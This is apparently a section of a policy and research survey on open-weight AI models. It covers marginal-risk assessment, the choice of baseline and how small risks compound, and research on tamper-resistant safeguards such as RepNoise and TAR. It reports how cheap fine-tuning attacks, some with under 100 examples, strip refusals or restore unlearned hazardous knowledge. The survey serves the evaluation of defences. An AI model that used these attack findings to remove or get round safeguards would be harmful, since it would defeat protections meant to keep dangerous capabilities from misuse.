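Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others first recommended this approach in a policy brief. They urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). In February 2024 a larger group, including Kapoor and Bommasani, turned the advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper defines open models as those with available weights, which others call open-weight models. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub.

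Their procedure has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open weights add to the risk, given those existing harms and defences.
5. Work out how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
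6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third step matters a lot for email scams because filters screen for phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model that writes scams quickly may therefore add less risk than expected. For biological weapons, the second step matters a lot. An open model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but so do pages on the open web, and the early studies had found no clear advantage over the internet.

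Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps. The studies covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of adults made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study could be sound in what it covered, but could not show on its own that open models had made society less safe.

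It also could not show that they had made no difference. *Beyond the Binary* makes the opposing argument, that people should not mistake the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. Both points are correct, but they do not settle who has to prove what before a release.

### Two cases with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats themselves, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low.

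The other threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used Photoshop to make them for years before open image models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But open models increased the scale of the harm and reduced the skill required. Someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no technical ability. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally not feasible to stop them spreading. They judged the marginal risk considerable and saw no convincing defence.

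These two verdicts support the method, since a single verdict on "open models" would have been wrong about one of the two threats. But the verdict on software flaws is less reliable now. It depended on a stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents were finding previously unknown flaws, and that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. This evidence does not isolate the contribution of open weights, but somebody would have to redo the 2024 analysis before relying on it.

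### NTIA's stricter definition

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a government report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the report in July 2024 and built it around marginal risk. Most of the companies and groups that commented wanted this approach, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some went further, including the software company Databricks, which wrote that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks even at the frontier, and GitHub, which said the evidence did not justify government restrictions.

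NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller AI models or other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. This is a demanding standard, because a new open model that gives criminals the same help as last year's open model has no marginal risk, however dangerous both are.

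The agency saw that people might abuse this reasoning, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It added that governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. The comparison was meant to avoid restricting open models more heavily than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

NTIA advised monitoring rather than restriction, but it also described a weakness in relying on evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public and can infer little from them about the next model, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its weights were public. NTIA thought this problem could continue unless research and monitoring improved.

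### How the Report took it up

The interim report of May 2024 had made the comparison in passing, and the full Report of January 2025 gave marginal risk a definition.

Bengio and colleagues keep the concept of marginal risk in the 2026 edition but are warier of it. They call it "one approach", say that estimating the effect of a release is complex and depends on context, and warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. They also say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept, but they do not extend this to more capable models.

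Kapoor and Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal risk test, were in the Report's 2026 writing group, and two of their co-authors, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, were senior advisers. The Report's use of the test is therefore not an independent endorsement of it. But the writing group also included Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper on the dangers of open release was one of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues had checked. The warier tone of 2026 therefore comes from a group with people on both sides of the debate.

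### What people gain from open weights

The benefit that Bengio and colleagues put first is access for people who could never afford to train a model. Kapoor and colleagues give a sense of the sums. Meta used 3.3 million chip-hours to train the Llama 2 family, and at the rental price of early 2024 the bill would have been:

3,300,000 × $1.80 ≈ $6 million

That expense was for a model well short of the frontier, and anyone who downloads Llama 2 avoids it. Speakers of small languages benefit most clearly, because a large company has little commercial reason to serve them well. Bengio and colleagues cite UCCIX, a language model for Irish, and NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, a model adapted to the language and culture of Taiwan.

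Evidence on the wider economic benefit is more limited. *Beyond the Binary* reports that GitHub, where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub credited open AI tools only indirectly. The paper's other figures are for open science and open-source software, and it acknowledges that specific studies of open-weight models are scarce. It seems fair to ask supporters of openness to measure its benefits, since they ask critics to measure the harm.

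The case for open weights is stronger in safety research. Researchers were able to expose the weakness of Llama 2's refusals because Meta had published the weights. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some research also needs a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project by Park and colleagues that simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have refused to write.

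The interim report had counted outside scrutiny as a benefit, but that scrutiny depends on more than the weights. David Thiel could find abuse images in LAION-5B because the dataset was public, and he could not have counted them from the weights of Stable Diffusion alone. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about bias, since researchers need to see a model's training data to know whether the model amplifies the prejudices in it. They note that the developers of major open models scored better than closed developers on a 2023 transparency index, but releasing weights does not oblige a company to reveal anything else.

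NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues both note that the privacy of running a model on one's own machines matters particularly in healthcare and finance, because rules there often limit what an organisation may send to outsiders. The benefit is smaller for the largest models because, as NTIA points out, people tend to run these in commercial data centres and so have to trust a cloud company instead of the developer. Criminals who use these services also have less privacy than it might seem, since a company that hosts open models knows which ones its customers use. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such hosts on some forms of monitoring.

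The last benefit is that open weights spread control over what models may say. The developer of a closed model decides this for everyone who uses it, whereas a school, newspaper or government using open weights can decide for itself. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about many services depending on one model. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because so many used the same makers' processors. Customised open models may differ enough to avoid failing together, though this is more a forecast than a finding. Open weights can also help small companies compete with their own applications, but Kapoor and colleagues do not expect them to weaken the hold of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

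NTIA applied its definition to benefits as well as risks. Supporters of openness seldom mention that if a new model adds almost no risk because an equally good one is already available, it adds almost no benefit for the same reason. A developer that counts only the risk its release adds beyond existing models cannot fairly claim the full benefits of openness.

### Which baseline?

Suppose an amateur attempts a harmful task, and a new open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, would give him a 6% chance of success. The figures below are invented to show how much the marginal risk can vary.

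| What he would use otherwise | Chance of success without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | 4 percentage points |
| A closed model on sale, with its filters working | 3% | 3 percentage points |
| The best open-weight model so far | 5% | 1 percentage point |

The developer could truthfully say that its model triples the risk, doubles it or raises it by a fifth. Only the last percentage point would count under NTIA's three conditions.

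The closed-model row also depends on how well the filters work. If the amateur can bypass them, the closed model may be as useful to him as the new open one, and the marginal risk falls towards zero. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safer, citing the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* narrows the choice of baseline to two: a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI (for example, by assuming the technology of 2023), and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The authors reviewed the main developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

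Companies have a reason to judge a model's risk against models their competitors have released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) made this comparison, openly or by implication. Under several of these policies, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Microsoft's policy mentioned open-weight models already available. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", a condition that becomes harder to meet as more comparable models are released.

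Open weights stay in this baseline permanently, while a closed model contributes less to it when the company improves its filters. Each more dangerous release raises the baseline that developers use to judge the next one, including developers of closed models who had no part in the earlier release.

Other industries also compare risks, but usually to maintain safety standards rather than to justify relaxing them. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The transport principle requires a railway to keep up with good practice, while an AI company that compares itself with the least protected model on the market only has to avoid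 being worse than that model.

The companies' reasoning has some merit, however. If a criminal can already download a model that does everything he wants, keeping a second one from him achieves little, and safeguards cost money. Williams and colleagues accept this intuition and list what must be true for it to hold: the criminal must know about the model that is already available, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both models that he could not get from one.

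They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A famous company's release reaches people who had never heard of its obscure equivalent, and models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination. So even a release that only equals an existing open model probably adds some risk. The added risk may be small for an expert who follows every release and larger for the amateur in the table. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows simply because more people use the model.

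### How small increases add up

Suppose that ten developers release open-weight models one after another. Each release raises some risk by 5% above the level the last one left, and every developer follows a rule that allows an increase of up to 10%. All ten releases pass. If the risk began at R₀, it ends at:

R₁₀ = R₀ × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × R₀

The total has risen by about 63%, and after fifteen releases it would have more than doubled. No developer broke the rule or made a mistake in its calculations. If they had all measured from the original level, the second release would have failed the test, because 1.05² is 1.1025, an increase of just over 10%.

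This is the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reaches the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic and add that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has itself warned of "risk creep". Companies have thus recognised the problem, but that does not make any one of them responsible for the total risk.

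*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post about AI developers in general, makes a blunter moral case against the marginal risk argument. It imagines a laboratory working on dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. With ten such laboratories, the monthly chance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Each laboratory could point out that the other nine were already running, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

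Courts have faced a similar argument. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Some legal systems hold all the operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they jointly caused. It is less clear how this would work for open weights. Bengio and colleagues say nobody has settled who should be responsible for the harm when a third party modifies a model and misuses it.

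How much a 63% increase matters depends on the starting risk. It may be tolerable if that risk is one in a million, but would be terrible if the risk of catastrophe is already one in a hundred. Williams and colleagues explain that this absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare, which is one reason people turned to marginal risk. The example also assumes that each model is more dangerous than the one before, and ten equally capable models would add much less risk.

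Most importantly, it assumes that society's defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after every release, the result is:

(1.05 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

The risk would then end slightly below where it started. Whether small increases accumulate therefore depends on how quickly defenders improve. Assessing this is the fifth step in Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, and probably the hardest.

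In 2026, a comparison with a fixed baseline of 2023 technology can show that the total risk has grown, but not whether withholding one more model would reduce it. A government needs to know both, while a developer deciding on a single release will naturally prefer the baseline that isolates its own contribution. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation is difficult to follow with open weights, because the models that created the risk are still in circulation. The remaining options are better defence or restraint over the next release.

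### The case for openness

Supporters of openness have good reason to stress that models can be used for defence. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models helped OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzer, test more of the code it was checking, and mention that Google has added language models to its malware-detection service. Bengio and colleagues add that Big Sleep, a Google agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

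These examples show that AI helps defenders, but they don't quite show that open weights do. Google can run its own models whether or not it publishes them. The argument for openness is stronger for a small software project or a public hospital that cannot pay a security company or send its code to one. But these organisations are often slow to install patches, and an attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that they have missed.

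Defence also works better against some threats than others. A programmer can patch a program within days of learning about a flaw, but no one can do the same for the human immune system. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves saw no good defence against sexual images made without consent. So the reply is fairly persuasive on cyberattacks, where the harm is usually repairable, but weak on the threats that worry critics most.

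Those who make the argument about power accept that open release may add risk, but say that keeping models closed has drawbacks too. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on those companies' judgement, prices and honesty about what the models can do. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure leaves this out. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

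Critics can accept all this and still want conditions on release, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes with its tiers. The two camps therefore disagree less about principle than about which models are dangerous enough to need conditions and what to do while evidence is missing. A dangerous release is permanent. Concentrated power is a serious harm too, but governments have other ways to act against it, such as competition law and funding for public computing centres.

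### Measuring an actual release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it posed no substantially greater danger than other existing models. OpenAI was measuring the marginal risk of its own open release against a baseline that already included AI.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who also worked on *Beyond the Binary*, criticise the choice of baseline in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They say the approach "may seem sensible" but depends on a "moving target" and has no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. With gpt-oss already public, either company could have argued that its own model added little risk.

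The criticism of the baseline is fair, but it concerns how OpenAI interpreted the result more than the test itself. If a developer publishes how well its altered model performs, and not only how it compares with rivals, others can redo the comparison with a different baseline. Such a test also produces evidence while the weights are still private, when NTIA feared there would be none.

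## Training models to resist tampering, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI measured what tampering could do to gpt-oss. Other researchers have tried to make tampering harder by training a model so that a harmful ability is hard to recover from its weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the aim is to make removing such a safeguard take an effort closer to retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

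A tamper-resistant model also has to remain useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could defeat every attacker by overwriting the weights with noise, but nobody could use the result. The model should keep its general abilities, and a law firm, for example, should still be able to fine-tune it on contracts.

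### Self-destructing models and representation noising

Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023. They worked with models similar to BERT, an older type designed to analyse text rather than write it. They used meta-learning, which means training a model with its future training in mind. Researchers usually do this to help a model learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson and colleagues looked for weights from which a model would learn a harmful task badly.

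Rosati and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with representation noising, or RepNoise. Each layer of a model turns text into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise in every layer, so that they should contain no information that fine-tuning could use to restore harmful abilities.

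Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected Llama 2 chat model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), who re-tested the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. By comparison, Yang and colleagues had needed about 100 examples to undo ordinary safety training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could overcome the protection.

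### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues published their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in August 2024. They mainly used it to restrict knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues pushed the model's representations of hazardous text towards random values, much as RepNoise does. The model then appears to lack this knowledge, but a little fine-tuning would restore it.

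The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers in two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the current weights for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop checks how well that attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will work less well. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times for weapons knowledge.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise:

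λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half of the expression concerns the attacker, and the second half protects the model's usefulness:

- **attack(θ)** is the set of weights the simulated attacker ends up with, and **E** is the average over the different attacks the program tries.
- **D_TR** is a collection of hazardous text. **L_TR** is a score that is low when the attacked model still handles this text badly.
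- **D_retain** is a collection of text on which the model should keep performing well. **L_retain** is a score that rises when the model gets worse at it.
- **λ_TR** and **λ_retain** set how much each half counts. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology and cybersecurity, and 3 and 1 for chemistry.

The usefulness score has two parts of its own:

L_retain = average over x of [L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G₀(x)‖²]

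Here x is a piece of text from D_retain and L_LM is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token. The last term is the squared distance between the model's current internal representation of x, h_θ(x), and its representation at the end of the first stage, h_G₀(x). Keeping that distance small helps preserve the model's general abilities while the program blocks the attacker.

Adjusting θ exactly would require calculating how each small change in the starting weights affects the weights 64 steps later. That may not be feasible, so TAR approximates the effect by treating the attack as a shift added to the starting weights and assuming that small changes in those weights don't alter the shift.

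The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a lot. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried something similar, the model's error shot up during the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attacker soon recovered. They chose entropy instead, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th possible next token. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which means the model is guessing. TAR rewards weights that leave the attacked model guessing about hazardous text. In the simulations, this eventually held the attacker back for the whole 64 steps.

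### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to weapons and cyberattacks but do not ask for hazardous information directly. A model that guesses scores 25%.

They then tried to break their own defence with 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the others. Most of these attacks ran for 500 steps, far longer than the simulated ones, and some used data the defence had not seen in training. The table gives average scores after all the attacks, with LLMU, the most resistant earlier unlearning method they tested, for comparison.

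| Subject | No defence | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The biology result is the most impressive because the undefended model scored furthest above guessing in biology, which left the most room for its score to drop. In chemistry and cybersecurity, it scored only about 20 points better than guessing.

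TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against ordinary Llama 3.

Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. A later version of their paper, which cites the re-test by Qi and colleagues, refers to hundreds of steps and 26 attacks.

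### The re-test of December 2024

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the protected models that the defences' developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defences could withstand. Qi had led the 2023 work on undoing safety training with a few examples, and his co-author Peter Henderson had proposed self-destructing models.

Qi and colleagues first shuffled the fine-tuning examples, which the RepNoise team's code had presented in the same order every time, and ran each attack five times. The published results were within the range they obtained, but in two of the three versions of the attack, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. When they replaced the RepNoise team's own fine-tuning program with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

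TAR also did worse in retests than its developers had reported. They had found that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model.

An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. Suppose an attack works only 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of five attempts works is:

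1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A defence that usually holds can therefore be nearly worthless against a patient attacker, and a published test with a single run may not reveal this.

The wording of the test also affected the scores. The first TAR model the team released scored about 25% on the biology questions in their standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's own chat format and read the full answers, the model scored above 45%. It had kept much of the knowledge, which the standard test had not detected.

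TAR's developers independently found an error in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness. However, it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, where the original Llama 3 scored 74.4%, and 21.1% on a programming test, where the original scored 54.7%. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects. The loss of about ten points in general knowledge had badly understated the damage, perhaps because a model can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test when it has trouble writing a sensible answer.

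Qi and colleagues also criticised averaging results across attacks. In biology, 20 of TAR's original 28 test attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used a very common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on to the weights. Qi and colleagues, like Tamirisa and colleagues, found that this form largely got past the defence. A sensible attacker would therefore choose it, but its success barely affected an average over 28 attacks.

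TAR seemed to work, when it did, by making the first few steps of an attacker's training so unstable that they damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues kept those steps stable, the attack worked reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with the earlier loss and had tried to avoid it by using entropy.

These findings do not prove that tamper resistance is impossible. Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make some attacks require more resources and that later versions could be better. But they argue that the original tests could easily have misled a developer or a government about how durable the safeguards were.

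### How fast unlearning comes undone

Two months later, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) published *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a broader comparison that included RepNoise and TAR. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 and tested 65 of the resulting models. Rosati was a co-author.

They gave each method a score that rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost usefulness. If W is a model's score on the hazardous biology questions and U is its general usefulness, then for an original model M and its unlearned version M′:

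S = {[W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]} ÷ [W(M) − W(guessing)]

A perfect method scores 1, and the original model scores 0. The best method, representation rerouting, scored 0.96 before anyone attacked it. It had reduced the model's hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, with very little loss of its other abilities.

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. For every method that had kept the model useful, they could recover more than 30 percentage points of hazardous knowledge. With representation rerouting, the score rose from 26% to 66%, compared with 70% for the original model. A single training step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

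TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than ten points. But Che and colleagues considered this resistance unremarkable because the TAR models produced such poor text that their overall score was just 0.09.

The length of the attacks may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the December re-test. Attacks in the re-test ran for 1,000 steps, while those used by Che and colleagues ended after 16. If TAR mainly disrupts the start of an attacker's training, it would look stronger in a short test than in a long one.

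### Fewer than 100 examples

In the second Key Update, published in November 2025, Bengio and his co-writers reported that fine-tuning on "fewer than 100 examples" could reverse unlearning. They said that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often also reverse methods that change how it represents a concept such as violence.

The figure is consistent with the two re-tests. Che and colleagues needed 64 examples for their single-step attack, and Qi and colleagues largely undid RepNoise with 100 harmless examples. The figure shows how little can be enough, so it doesn't mean that every method fails this quickly under every attack.

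Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often claim resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. That figure seems more favourable to defenders, but steps and examples are different measures, because an attacker can train on the same examples repeatedly. With 100 examples and batches of 32, for instance, 300 steps would go through the whole set 96 times. A safeguard could therefore withstand several hundred steps and still fail against an attacker with fewer than 100 examples.

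Several hundred steps are also cheap. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200. At that rate, 300 steps would cost about $6. Casper and colleagues say that even against much stronger defences, an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but the post says nobody had rigorously studied whether larger models also need more steps to break. This matters because nearly all the experiments use models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, and the most capable open-weight models are far larger.

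Collecting the harmful examples could be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing time, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big an obstacle it is. It also may not last. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites research suggesting that an attacker can bring out harmful abilities by training on answers from a model with working safeguards.

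### Why the defender has the harder task

TAR minimises the attacker's average success over the attacks in its training set. A developer that is about to release a model needs something much stronger, which is a low value for:

max L_TR(attack(θ)), over every attack anyone might try

An attacker needs only one method that works. Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar defenses train models against a narrow range of attacks. They suggest using a wider range, training for longer, or starting during pre-training, but say there may be fundamental limits to what a developer can remove from a finished model.

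Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can tamper with it by deleting some of its connections, merging it with another model, or storing its weights less precisely. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes.

There is also good evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has truly lost a body of knowledge, training it on unrelated material cannot bring that knowledge back. Yet training on harmless examples restored most of the harmful answers in the RepNoise model. The TAR model regained most of its biology knowledge after fine-tuning on the text that its developers had used to preserve its other abilities. Both methods had apparently hidden the knowledge without erasing it, much as Jain and colleagues had found with ordinary fine-tuning.

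A developer can try to suppress more dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. The second TAR model had trouble with basic microbiology because the suppression spread too far. Even successful removal may not be enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a capable model can learn from its prompt, so a user can supply the missing information along with the question.

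### No agreed way to measure tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating model safeguards to rating a safe. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows which tools were considered and for how long, and doesn't conclude that the safe will withstand every attack. Developers of model safeguards have made broader claims on less evidence.

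Tests of tamper resistance have no common unit for measuring an attack. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and effort as possible measures, but results in one can't easily be converted into another. Even when two teams both report that their defences survive 1,000 steps, one may have used large batches of well-chosen examples and the other small batches of poor ones.

Another difficulty is measuring how long safeguards last under attack. Suppose two models refuse 90% of harmful requests before an attack and 10% after it, but one loses its safeguards after 20 fine-tuning steps and the other after 900. A test run only before and after the attack would rate them equally. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, therefore measures a model's safety throughout fine-tuning and uses the results to calculate a "tamper resistance integral" for comparing models.

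Even a perfect test of resistance to fine-tuning might miss the easiest attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

A standard test may not need to include every attack, however. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success among their 11 attacks. If that holds for other models, a small, varied set of attacks could reveal most weaknesses. Their stronger fine-tuning attack also did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models, so tampering tests can give a cautious estimate of other risks too. But all 65 models came from one Llama 3 model.

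Qi and colleagues describe a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. After a decade of this research, attackers were still breaking defences published at leading conferences, often with small changes to known methods.

### The defences and re-tests of 2026

In the most thorough comparison so far, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find its most effective version. They only counted attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal.

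They scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst result 0.12 lower than ordinary Llama 3's. But before any attack, its general capability score was about 0.18, while ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.45. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

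Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion weights. No defence withstood the full-strength attacks. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) made almost no difference on two of the three models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models, which still gave harmful answers after an attack.

The defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted its settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such protection could still be valuable to a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but it would do little to stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

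*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), another re-test, gives its conclusion in its title.

For unlearning, the Key Update's figure of fewer than 100 examples still seems right, and the true number may be even lower. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work that broke leading methods with as few as ten examples on unrelated subjects. For the newer defences that protect refusals, the figure is unconfirmed. Hossain and colleagues stripped the refusals from two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, using 64 examples, but neither model had a special defence. For defended models, they report harmfulness scores after the strongest attack, which show that the defences fail but not how few examples are needed to break them. Booster's success against the weaker attack suggests that, on some models, a small amount of harmful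 data may no longer be enough.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* aims to stop a released model from learning a chosen ability from new data, while keeping its normal usefulness. This is harder than protecting refusals because the attacker may supply knowledge the model never had. Other researchers have tried teaching models false information about hazardous procedures, but Casper and colleagues say such changes don't generalise reliably and can disturb a model's other beliefs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions work on safety limits that a developer could verify mathematically, but nobody has yet demonstrated these on a frontier model.

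Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse. They did not test models whose developers had filtered a dangerous subject out of the training data. An attacker has to teach such a model the subject instead of uncovering knowledge already in it.

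## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data, 2025 to 2026

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data before a model is trained. Fine-tuning can still remove a filtered model's refusals, but the model will lack the knowledge to answer. To get useful help, an attacker must also find good text on the subject and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues see promise in this approach because models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training.

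The International AI Safety Report's assessment of filtering became more favorable after the January 2025 edition, apparently largely because of *Deep Ignorance*, a paper O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025. They worked at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a group that does open research on AI. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

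### How the filter worked

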